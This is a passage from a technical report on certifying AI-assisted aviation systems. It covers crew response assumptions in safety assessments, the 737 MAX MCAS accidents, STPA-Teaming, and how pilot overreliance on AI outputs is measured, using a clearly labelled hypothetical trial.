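The case for "teaming" is that a single pilot who trades tasks with a system during a flight needs to know what it is doing and will do next, and to give it information. Neogi and colleagues criticise the older approach of listing what people do better and what machines do better, because it assigns each task to one or the other and neglects how they work together. They also note that a single pilot, even with advanced automation, lacks the benefits of a second pilot. EASA uses the idea of collaboration to derive requirements that designers of a simple tool could leave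 out, such as good two-way communication at Level 2B.

However, Neogi and colleagues set a demanding standard for a teammate. The machine must be able to scan and analyse its surroundings, make decisions towards its goal and learn from what happens, with some independence from the people it works with. The people and the machine must also depend on each other's contributions. The NASA team says that current systems are not this autonomous.

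The requirement to learn is especially hard to meet. Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen at approval, and the FAA regards systems that keep learning in service as a research topic. A frozen system could still update its information about a particular flight, which may count as learning in a weak sense. If learning means changing its behaviour based on experience, no system within the scope of Issue 02 could be a teammate by NASA's standard, even at 2B.

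People may treat an AI system as a teammate anyway. According to Neogi and colleagues, a machine that *appears* able to act independently, adapt and learn can trigger people's inclination to cooperate socially, which they see as part of how a machine becomes a teammate. The misunderstanding the FAA fears could arise in the same way, since a system with a fluent voice may appear to have these abilities when it does not. EASA concedes that AI systems have only a "situation representation" and that it writes of "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

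The FAA does not support its warning with an experiment comparing pilots told they had a "copilot" with pilots told they had a tool. The nearest evidence is indirect. Student participants in Skitka's research made more errors if they felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility. The word "teammate" could increase overreliance if it encourages that feeling, but Skitka did not test the word.

The FAA's argument is most convincing for the language used with pilots, in manuals, training and the system's own speech. Engineers can design good communication and handovers without telling pilots that the system is a colleague. EASA may be moving in this direction, although it has not given this reason. Its 2026 announcement and conference paper both describe Level 2 as cooperation and collaboration, and neither names the level "teaming".

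### When one acts and another answers

Changing the word would not remove the practical difficulty that Neogi and colleagues call an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and a different agent is responsible for its outcome. A pilot who slows the aircraft herself knows what she has done and why. If a system slows it and she is responsible for the result, she has to find out what the system is doing, compare that with what it should be doing and be ready to take over in time. She has this extra work only because the system took over the original task.

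Their example is an automated hover mode for eVTOL aircraft, which can be hard to control as they change from flying on the wing to flying on the rotors. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, in which case the pilot must notice that it has engaged. It could command a rate of deceleration, in which case she must judge whether the aircraft will stop before the pad. Or it could bring the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point, in which case she must confirm that the point is the right one. Some of these designs could require her to look at the displays frequently when she also needs to look outside.

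EASA says that the user remains accountable throughout Level 2, although the system carries out actions and, at 2B, makes some decisions without her approval. Pilots already answer for what the autopilot does, but this arrangement works only if they have the time and information to monitor the system. In the Penn State model of drone deliveries, checks could come too late because other tasks came first. A pilot in that position would be responsible for actions she had no real chance to oversee.

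If a Level 2 system landed on the trolley, the pilot would be accountable under EASA's scheme because she could have overridden it. The FAA's reasoning would also direct attention to the designer, both for the false output and for the duties left to the pilot. The two positions are compatible, since a designer can be responsible for a system and a pilot for supervising it. But the FAA's account makes it easier to ask whether the designer gave the pilot a task she could do.

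The older arrangement no longer works at Level 3. EASA says in Issue 02 that the transfer of authority will require specific work on accountability, and its conference paper still lists "Who remains responsible" under advanced automation as a question for authorities to raise. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong uses the example of an air taxi that has to change its route in flight. He argues that being able to calculate a new route does not give the aircraft the authority to choose it, so certifying the machine has to be accompanied by rules on what it may decide. If nobody is supervising the flight, responsibility for that choice has to rest with a company or a person who was not there when the aircraft made it.

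## What safety assessments assume about the pilot

As long as a pilot on board is responsible for the flight, the manufacturer has to predict what the pilot will do when something goes wrong. Engineers record these predictions during design, long before any airline pilot has flown the aircraft. Each prediction, called a crew response assumption, states that the crew will notice a failure and act correctly in time. These assumptions can change how reliable the equipment has to be.

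### From a failure to a reliability figure

Assumptions about the pilot enter a safety assessment through the functional hazard assessment. For example, an electric motor tilts the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to trim the nose up or down. The analysts first list a failure, such as the motor running without a command. They then state the expected crew response, which is to switch off the motor and trim by hand. Next they judge how severe the remaining effects would be after that response, and the severity determines the reliability they must demonstrate.

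The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large aeroplanes, sets out the scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
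| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to do their tasks reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These rates are guidelines for judging an analysis, and meeting one does not guarantee approval. A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure.

Section 1309 makes the link between severity and probability a legal requirement. It also requires designers to alert the crew in time to act and to reduce the chance that crew errors create further hazards. Section 1302, on controls and displays, applies whether or not anything has failed, so an aircraft could meet the reliability figures and still not comply because a display is easy to misread.

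Two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, help applicants comply with section 1309. ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, including how to turn requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for its hardware and software. ARP4761A describes the safety analyses. According to Neogi and colleagues, it requires analysts to describe the expected crew response to each failure and the effect on the crew, the other occupants and the aircraft. A separate human factors team does the work that supports those descriptions.

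### What a good response is worth

The FAA calls the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it an "alleviating factor" when analysts rate the failure's severity. If the analysts expect a runaway trim motor to destroy the aircraft, the rules allow it to happen about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. If they expect the crew to stop the motor, they may rate the failure as major. The rules then allow it to happen 10,000 times as often, and allow a single faulty sensor to cause it.

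For the risk of a crash to stay at one in a billion, crews would have to mishandle no more than one runaway in 10,000, but nobody has to show that they meet this standard. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so analysts make a yes-or-no judgement instead. If the crew can recognise the indications and the required actions don't overload them, analysts may assume the crew takes those actions.

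Leaving a pilot error rate out of a safety assessment is defensible, because an invented rate would look more exact than it was, and pilots also rescue flights in ways no assessment credits. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of the malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the problem.

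The FAA's guidance also requires analysts to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all, and it bars them from using crew action as a substitute for sound design. They should verify that the indications appear, that crews will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. A conclusion that the crew can be expected to do so needs good evidence, because a factor of 10,000 in the assessment may depend on it.

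### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents showed what can happen when there is too little evidence for assumptions about the pilot. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

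MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS trimmed the nose down when the flaps were up, the pilot was flying by hand, and one sensor showed too high an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed down again five seconds later.

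The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, examined how Boeing had assessed this system. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as major. The rating depended on four assumptions:

- Crews readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it with ordinary control movements.
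- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot immediately trims away any extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and test guidance. It also tested MCAS failures with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots evaluate it again in a simulator and kept the rating.

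The simulator tests left out the false sensor reading that caused the nose to drop on the accident flights. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian. The false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings did not match. The crews were already dealing with these warnings when the nose began to drop.

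The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 nose-down inputs in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches to cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data were consistent with the electric trim being switched back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

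A different crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same sensor fault. They too countered several inputs before the captain cut off the trim. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB found that pilots' responses on all three flights, including this one, differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions.

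The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. The failure was probably also harder to recognise because Boeing had expected crews to identify *continuous* nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and then started again. The NTSB's conclusion explains one part of the accidents, because the agency examined certification using preliminary accident reports, while Indonesia and Ethiopia led the accident investigations.

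In this case, the people who assessed the system relied too much on the crew. The pilots hardly overrelied on the automation, since they kept opposing it.

### What changed afterwards

In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure on the 737 MAX and other large aeroplanes. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for systems that show a crew which action to take first.

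Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that the act requires the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on flight deck human factors. The act also added a section to the U.S. Code requiring assumptions about pilot response to rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to account for expert consensus on realistic response times. That section defines a transport airplane as an airline type with at least 30 passenger seats, or a cargo version of one, so a four-passenger air taxi is far below the size threshold.

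The expert consensus needed improvement. Shortly after the act passed, the FAA (2021) was starting to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

In August 2024 the FAA issued a new version of section 1309, along with the advisory circular already described, which replaced guidance from 1988. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA notice that contains the rule, is mostly about failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs, and the four NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed all date from before 2018. The FAA's response to the MAX accidents is mainly in the circular, where the agency says it is carrying out Congress's instruction to emphasise documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Using the circular is voluntary, and it still treats crew action as a yes-or-no question, with firmer instructions for justifying a yes.

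The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and grouped its own under twelve topics, including flight crew assumptions, pilot response time and the choice of representative test pilots. A separate guide (GAMA, 2024) describes a method for predicting crew errors.

Authorities asked SAE's safety assessment and human factors committees to address the problem together. Their joint effort began with a description of how safety and human factors specialists should work together on the hazard assessment. SAE's document on the subject is AIR7127, *Human Considerations in Functional Hazard Assessments*, which Neogi and colleagues listed as a 2024 draft. They wrote in 2025 that manufacturers test crew responses under their own internal processes and that industry still had no well-established document on how to validate those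 responses. They expect this gap to matter more for eVTOL aircraft, because there is less experience from which to predict how pilots will respond.

### The landing adviser's entry

A false CLEAR from the landing adviser belongs in a hazard assessment even though no component has broken, because the FAA requires analysts to look for failures "to function as intended." Analysts would expect the pilot to inspect the pad at 150 feet, see the obstacle and climb away to make a second approach, but several people may die if she doesn't.

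If the analysts accept her inspection and rate the false CLEAR as major, the FAA allows it about once in 100,000 flights. The limit is per flight because the failure matters only in one phase of flight. The hypothetical adviser shows a false CLEAR once in 10,000 approaches. With one approach per flight, that is ten times the limit for a major failure and 100,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

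Even this figure is generous, because it assumes the pad is clear on 199 of every 200 approaches. The FAA accepts such an assumption only if statistically valid data support it. Without the data, analysts would have to assume the pad is blocked on every approach, and the adviser misses one blocked pad in 50. The FAA's figures apply to large aeroplanes, and an air taxi would have its own negotiated requirements, but the gap is so wide that some adjustment would not close it.

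The pilot's contribution depends just as much on the numbers. Even if pilots caught nine in ten of the obstacles behind false marks, the operator with 100 pilots and about 40 false marks a year would still have about four landings on obstacles every year.

An aircraft descending from 300 feet at 500 feet a minute reaches the pad in 36 seconds. At 150 feet, the pilot has 18 seconds left to detect the grey shape, identify it as an object on the pad, decide to reject the adviser's mark and act.

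The flight recorder on the Ethiopian aircraft gives a rough idea of how long a trained pilot can take to respond. The first nose-down input lasted nine seconds, and the captain began trimming against it about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. The recorder can't show when he noticed the movement, so three and 12 seconds can serve as a fast and a slow case. The table assumes that the pilot needs three seconds to recognise the trolley, and that the aircraft takes four seconds to stop descending once she commands a climb.

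| Height above the pad | Fast case: acts 3 seconds after recognition | Slow case: acts 12 seconds after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| She starts to look | 150 feet | 150 feet |
| She recognises the trolley | 125 feet | 125 feet |
| She commands a climb | 100 feet | 25 feet |
| Lowest point | About 83 feet | About 8 feet |

In the fast case she has plenty of room, but in the slow case she passes just above the trolley. If a radio call delayed her look by two seconds in the slow case, she would come down on the pad. An assessment that listed only "pilot inspects the pad and breaks off the approach" would not distinguish the two cases.

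One captain's response to a trim failure can't establish how long a landing pilot would need. She might be quicker, since she makes the same decision on every approach and has only one action to take. She might also be slower, because her aircraft is flying normally and the display shows CLEAR, whereas the captain had a heavy control column and a dropping nose as signs of a problem.

That is also where the FAA's checks are hardest to apply. They start with an indication of the failure, and a false CLEAR produces none. The only warning is the trolley in the camera picture, which the pilot sees if she inspects it as closely as the procedure asks. An analyst who counts on that inspection assumes she stays vigilant, but steady, reliable automation weakened vigilance in the experiments with students. Neogi and colleagues argue that too little time, too little situation awareness or faded skills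 can rule out a crew response as a safeguard, and in some eVTOL control failures it is unclear what she could do.

### Looking for unsafe combinations

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts take one function at a time and work out what happens if it fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from the accidents to be avoided. Analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the aircraft, with the commands each can give and the information each receives. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or too short a time. They then look for reasons a controller might do so, such as a false belief about the state of the landing pad.

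None of this requires a broken part, so the method is well suited to cases where a trained model is wrong while working normally and where a pilot acts reasonably on bad information.

STPA-Teaming extends the method to people and machines that share control. A gap, an overlap, a handover or a mismatch in authority can make two actions dangerous together even if each would be harmless alone. As Neogi and colleagues describe it, analysts first add features of teamwork to the diagram, such as shared authority or authority that shifts during the flight. An algorithm then helps them search for unsafe combinations of commands without listing every possible one. They also look for causes in the teamwork itself.

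At the vertiport, the search might find the case where a worker walks onto the pad after the adviser has shown CLEAR. If the adviser checks the pad only once and the pilot, now looking outside for traffic, expects it to warn her of changes, neither is monitoring the pad. Both have done their jobs, so an analyst who studied them separately could easily miss the problem. If a later version could also command a climb by itself, the analyst would need to examine an overlap, in which the aircraft climbs while the pilot is still trying to land.

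The MAX had a combination of this kind. The pilot trimmed the nose up, MCAS waited five seconds and trimmed it down, and the pilot had to trim up again. Analysts using STPA look for this sort of interaction, but that is easy to say in hindsight. A team using it in 2016 might not have included a faulty sensor and a cockpit full of alerts in its diagram.

To find out whether such complicated sharing of control is common, the MIT team analysed 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems, some in service and others still concepts or prototypes. They looked for nine features, including shared authority, transfers of authority and members joining or leaving the team. All nine appeared in the set, and the systems not yet in service tended to have more of them. Neogi and colleagues conclude that authorities need accepted ways of analysing these features before such aircraft fly.

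The sample only partly supports that conclusion. Most of the 101 came from the literature on teaming, where elaborate teamwork is expected, and Neogi and colleagues say the set does not necessarily represent aerospace systems in general. A concept may also lose some of its more ambitious features before anyone builds it. The count does not show whether systems with more of these features have more accidents.

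These methods have limits that more careful analysis will not remove. An analyst can find only combinations that the diagram allows. Researchers at Iowa State University, working on a related method, similarly noted that if the design model omits a dangerous scenario, a successful computer check of the model cannot be trusted to show that the aircraft is safe. STPA-Teaming still relies partly on rules of thumb to suggest new causes, and Neogi and colleagues accept that no process will identify every hazard in a complex system.

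STPA also identifies scenarios without estimating how often they would occur. It can identify the case where the adviser shows CLEAR, the pad is blocked and the pilot lands, and it can help an engineer remove some of the causes. The engineer has to test pilots with the display to find out whether they would land in one in ten such cases or nine in ten.

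## How human performance with AI is measured

To learn how often pilots would land on a false CLEAR, an engineer has to show them false CLEARs on the display and count how often they land. Aviation assessments usually address the broader question of whether people can still do their jobs with the new system, using evidence about workload, awareness, control and trust. A system can do well on all of these without anyone having measured how often pilots land on a false CLEAR.

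### From a claim to a verdict

SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, has published a procedure called the Human Performance Assessment Process. *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process* (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017) explains that a project starts from claims it has to prove. Four broad claims cover people's roles, their work with the technical system, teamwork, and the transition to the new way of working. Each divides into narrower claims. For example, the claim that a role suits human capabilities includes the claim that people can achieve their tasks in normal, abnormal and degraded conditions. The process lists the evidence that would satisfy each narrow claim and suggests activities that could produce it, such as task analyses, workshops or simulations.

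The specialists first study the new concept and what it would replace. They then select the claims the concept affects, list the problems and benefits they expect, and write a plan. After carrying out the plan, they turn the results into recommendations and requirements. They then report their findings and judge whether the concept is ready for the next stage of development.

Projects don't always follow the procedure. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed found that 21 areas of SESAR's first programme called for this kind of assessment, but projects had applied it in 13. The reasons for the gaps included a lack of available specialists and the difficulty of bringing an outsider into a project already under way.

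SESAR (2023) applied the procedure to an improved tool that predicts where aircraft will fly, warns controllers of conflicts and, in one version, ranks possible solutions. SESAR does not describe the tool as AI, but the same claims would apply to an AI tool that did the same job. SESAR found that eight of the twelve claims at this level were relevant, and tested them mainly in real-time simulations with controllers.

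In a simulation based on Sofia's airspace, nine licensed, active controllers handled traffic recorded on the busiest day of 2019, increased by 10%. They worked through two reference scenarios without the new tool and three with it, in which 0%, 30% and 50% of aircraft sent down detailed data on their planned routes. The designers added emergencies, military activity and blocks of closed airspace. The reference scenarios allowed the team to tell whether workload rose or fell compared with current practice, which is easier to establish than whether it was acceptable in itself.

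At the end, the team marked each issue as closed, open or cancelled. For example, it closed the issue of operating methods in normal conditions after controllers found the methods clear. It left open the question of whether controllers could switch to working manually in time, because the scenarios had not directly tested this. These decisions involve a good deal of judgement. Based on the same finding, that workload fell in two of the simulations, the team closed the workload issue under the heading of tasks but left it open under the division of work between person and machine. In another assessment, SESAR concluded from workshops and simulations that the concepts met all the criteria for their stage.

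The conflict-detection assessment has a more serious gap. One of its claims was that controllers' trust in the automated functions would be "appropriate", but the only problem listed under this claim was that controllers might not trust the tool. Because too much trust was not listed, the plan did not require anyone to introduce errors into the tool's output and check whether controllers noticed them.

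### An AI tool in the simulator

According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, most existing methods for assuring human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, were not developed with AI in mind. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) tried a broader method on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain. The prototype uses machine learning to estimate when each arriving aircraft will land, then proposes an order for landings and take-offs. It comes from HAIKU, the European research project behind the remote-tower assistant, and is Level 2A on EASA's scale.

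Their method rates each area of performance as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable by comparison with current operations. If the evidence fits two ratings, the area receives both. The developers tested the assistant in eight sessions with tower controllers in a realistic training simulator. Safety and human factors were still rated as either tolerable or acceptable, with considerable uncertainty. Controllers liked the assistant's explanations and found it useful for spotting conflicts early. But Stroeve and colleagues listed possible overreliance, and sequencing errors that a controller might not detect, as negative and uncertain factors. They proposed feeding wrong sequences into further simulations to see whether controllers would catch them.

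Such trials stay small partly because they take so much work. Stroeve and colleagues put the effort for the simulations at eight people for 90 days, compared with six people for one day to check the design against a list of human factors requirements. That check is worth doing, but it can't show what a controller does when the assistant is wrong.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a way to put AI agents through the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers take, with expert instructors helping to judge them. Because the instructors assess the AI rather than work with it, their marks would help an authority estimate how often the AI is wrong, but not how often a controller working with it would follow its errors.

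### Simulator evaluations for the flight deck

Manufacturers already test crew responses in simulators. But Neogi and colleagues say that new ways of dividing work between pilots and machines will need new evidence from dedicated studies, such as those NASA is running on automation, training and procedures for eVTOL aircraft.

An evaluation of the landing adviser would have the same parts as SESAR's assessment. The claim would be that a pilot who sees CLEAR above a blocked pad will notice the obstacle and climb away in time. The scenario would have to include other likely conditions that evening, such as the low sun, the crosswind and the radio call. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the false sensor reading and the alerts that came with it, which shows why such conditions matter. The participants should resemble the pilots who will fly the aircraft, since a company test pilot who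 knows the adviser's weaknesses is likely to look harder at the pad.

The team should also set the acceptance criterion before the first run. It might require every pilot to command a climb before the aircraft descends below 50 feet, which would leave the aircraft about 33 feet above the pad at its lowest point, using the earlier figures. If the team chose the limit after seeing the results, it could easily pick one that every pilot had met.

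### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a run, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. On other scales, participants rate how much spare capacity they had, or give a quick rating every few minutes during the run. SESAR's conflict-detection team used both kinds.

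Averages tend to hide short peaks in demand. If demand stays at 30 out of 100 for nine and a half minutes and jumps to 95 for the last 30 seconds, the average is only 33, yet those 30 seconds are when the pilot has to inspect the landing pad. A low score may also mean either that the tool has taken over tedious work or that the pilot has stopped checking.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, can track workload from second to second without interrupting anyone. But pupils also react to light, and heart rate also rises with excitement or movement. People differ so much that each participant needs their own baseline. Even a clean signal doesn't show what the pilot is working on.

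Workload is harder to interpret when the system changes the person's tasks during a session. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes CODA, an early SESAR project that aims to shift tasks between controller and machine as conditions change. Average workload for such a session would combine minutes when the controller did a task with minutes when the machine did it.

The standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulator at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's records, so the score does not depend on how aware participants think they are.

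SAGAT's questions can, however, change what people pay attention to. If the experimenter freezes an approach at 120 feet and asks what is on the pad, the pilot may look at the pad more carefully next time. SAGAT also tests memory, so a pilot who knows where to find the battery reading but doesn't remember it gets the question wrong. It also can't be used in real flight, because the aircraft can't be frozen.

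Questionnaires avoid the interruption by asking people to rate their own awareness. SESAR's team had also planned to use probes, which are questions put to controllers about the traffic, but it lists only questionnaires as measures of situation awareness in its simulations. Someone who missed the trolley, however, doesn't know she missed it and may rate her awareness highly. The pilots in the 1998 study who "remembered" cues that had never been there would have been poor judges of their own awareness.

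### Response time and handling

To measure response time, researchers have to decide when to start the clock. In an engine fire they can start it at the alarm, but a false CLEAR has no comparable signal. The clock could start when the trolley first becomes visible or when the adviser displays CLEAR, and the two choices may give very different times.

Average response times can also mislead when some pilots never respond. Suppose eight of ten pilots climb away within three seconds and the other two land on the trolley. The average for the pilots who responded is at most three seconds, even though a fifth of the sample crashed. Researchers should therefore report how many pilots failed to respond and how long the slowest took, alongside any average.

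Handling-qualities ratings come from test flying. A pilot flies a defined task, such as holding a hover within set limits, then answers a series of questions that lead to a rating on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale. Ratings from 1 to 3 mean the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the pilot can do the task adequately, but the aircraft has faults worth correcting. Ratings from 7 to 9 mean the pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort, and 10 means the pilot would lose control during some part of it.

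This is a good test of whether a pilot can fly the aircraft precisely, but it gives little evidence of whether she would notice a wrong AI output. She could fly a stable approach and still land on the trolley. On an eVTOL aircraft with indirect flight control, the computers may make the aircraft easy enough to handle that it earns a handling rating of 2, even if the pilot misunderstands what the automation will do next.

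### Trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with statements such as "the system is reliable". The answers help predict whether people will switch a system on, but not what they will do with a particular output. People can rely on a system more or less than their stated trust suggests.

Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong directives. In SESAR's assessment, by contrast, controllers rated their trust in the conflict-detection tool as medium to high, but observers of the Sofia simulation reported that they did not rely on it alone. The controllers kept scanning for conflicts and considered their own solutions. The SESAR evidence is weaker because the trust rating summarises several simulations, while the observation comes from one of them. Still, an assessor with only the questionnaires would probably have worried more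 about the controllers than about the students.

Researchers therefore need to record what people do, and a system's design can make this difficult. With the sequence assistant at Alicante, a controller accepts a new order by following it. If the controller does nothing, the new order stops blinking after ten seconds and stays on the display. The computer's log is the same whether the controller agreed with the change or was looking elsewhere. An eye tracker would help to separate the two cases, although a person can look at something and fail to take it in.

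A pilot can also agree with the adviser without relying on it. If she judges for herself that the pad is empty and then sees CLEAR, she would have landed anyway. Researchers can measure the adviser's contribution by asking for the pilot's own judgement before showing her the mark, or by running a comparison group without the adviser, as Skitka did. If, for example, unaided pilots land on 10% of blocked pads and pilots shown a false CLEAR land on 30%, the adviser accounts for about 20 of those 30 percentage points.

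Once the researchers have recorded the outcomes, they can calculate two rates:

- Overreliance rate = P(accept | AI wrong), the share of wrong outputs that people accept.
- Underreliance rate = P(reject | AI right), the share of right outputs that people reject.

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate has its own denominator. Researchers can calculate the overreliance rate only if the AI is wrong during the trial. They could not calculate it from the eight tower simulator sessions because nobody had deliberately given the controllers wrong sequences.

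### An invented trial of 400 approaches

In a hypothetical study, ten pilots each fly 40 simulated approaches with the landing adviser. The adviser is wrong on 40 of the 400 approaches, each time showing CLEAR above a blocked pad. It is right on the other 360, including some where it shows BLOCKED above a blocked pad.

| | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
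| AI right | 342 | 18 | 360 |

The overreliance rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, and the underreliance rate is 18 out of 360, or 5%. Dividing both counts by all 400 approaches would give 3% and 4.5%, and overreliance would look like the smaller problem.

The two rates depend on how well pilots can tell wrong marks from right ones, and on how suspicious they have to be before they reject a mark. Signal detection theory measures these two factors separately. It assumes that each approach gives the pilot some level of suspicion, which is higher on average when the mark is wrong, although some right marks arouse more suspicion than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average levels of suspicion for right and wrong marks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level at which the pilot starts rejecting marks, measured from the midpoint between those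 averages.

Let H be the share of wrong marks that pilots reject, which is 0.70, and F the share of right marks that they reject, which is 0.05. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Then:

- d' = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.524 − 1.645) = 0.56

A d' of zero would mean that the pilots could not tell wrong marks from right ones, so 2.17 is fairly good. The positive criterion means that they leaned towards accepting. With the same d' but no leaning either way (c = 0), they would have accepted about 14% of the wrong marks and rejected about 14% of the right ones. A warning that only makes pilots more suspicious lowers c, so they accept fewer wrong marks but reject more right ones. To reduce both errors, the designers would have to raise d', for instance with a clearer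 picture of the pad.

With two possible marks, rejecting a wrong one leads to the right action, so the pilots and adviser together acted correctly on 342 + 28 = 370 approaches, or 92.5%, compared with 90% for the adviser alone. If all 18 correct marks that the pilots rejected were CLEARs, the pilots reduced the number of landings on obstacles from 40 to 12 but made 18 needless climbs.

This comparison depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If the pilots' two rates stayed the same, the team would make fewer total errors than the AI alone only if the AI was wrong more than about once in 15 approaches. If it was wrong once in 10,000, the AI alone would be right 99.99% of the time and the team about 95%. Over 10,000 approaches, the pilots would prevent an average of 0.7 landings on an obstacle and make about 500 needless climbs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a second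 approach is, especially with a low battery, but an accuracy score gives both errors equal weight.

The 30% is also a rough estimate. Even if the 40 wrong marks were independent tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. They aren't independent, because each pilot saw four of them. The 12 acceptances could have come from three pilots who accepted all four of theirs, while the other seven caught everything. The result would then be better evidence of differences between pilots than of how a typical pilot performs, and it would come from only ten people.

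### What a safety case needs

A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For the landing adviser, it would need the probability that the adviser is wrong *and* the pilot follows it:

P(uncaught error) = P(AI wrong) × P(accept | AI wrong)

If an AI makes one error in 10,000 approaches and the overreliance rate is 30%, 3 errors go uncaught in every 100,000 approaches. That is three times the FAA's guideline rate for a major failure on a large aeroplane and 30,000 times its rate for a catastrophic failure, which is 1 in a billion.

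Suppose the designers improve the display, and pilots in a new trial catch all 60 wrong marks. The overreliance rate in the trial is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If pilots really missed 5% of wrong marks, they would still have a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 5%. In general, zero misses in *n* wrong marks puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*.

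With a miss rate of 5%, there would be 5 uncaught errors in a million approaches. This is half the rate allowed for a major failure, but 5,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one. To meet the catastrophic limit of 1 in a billion, pilots could miss no more than one wrong mark in 100,000. To demonstrate that, they would have to catch about 300,000 wrong marks without a miss, which would take about 3 million approaches if the adviser was wrong on one in ten.

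Nobody will run that trial. Simulator trials can show that a display is poor, but they can support only a modest claim that one is good. If an uncaught error could destroy the aircraft, the safety case needs a more accurate AI or a separate safeguard that doesn't depend on the pilot. The regulator has to decide how much credit to give the pilot's check.

### Rare errors

The formula above holds if the overreliance rate is the one that applies in service. The usual mistake is to use the rate from a trial. In the invented trial, the adviser was wrong once in ten approaches, so every pilot soon learned to be wary. In service, a pilot would see a false CLEAR about once in two and a half years. Her chance of missing it probably depends on how rare false CLEARs are, so the two numbers being multiplied are linked.

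Signal detection theory shows how strong this link could be. If the adviser's error rate falls from one in ten approaches to one in 10,000, the odds that a mark is right rise from 9:1 to 9,999:1. A pilot who weighed the two errors as before would then need evidence about 1,100 times as strong before rejecting a mark. With a d' of 2.17, her criterion would rise from 0.56 to 3.79. The table shows this shift and a much smaller one, both with eyesight, display and sensitivity unchanged.

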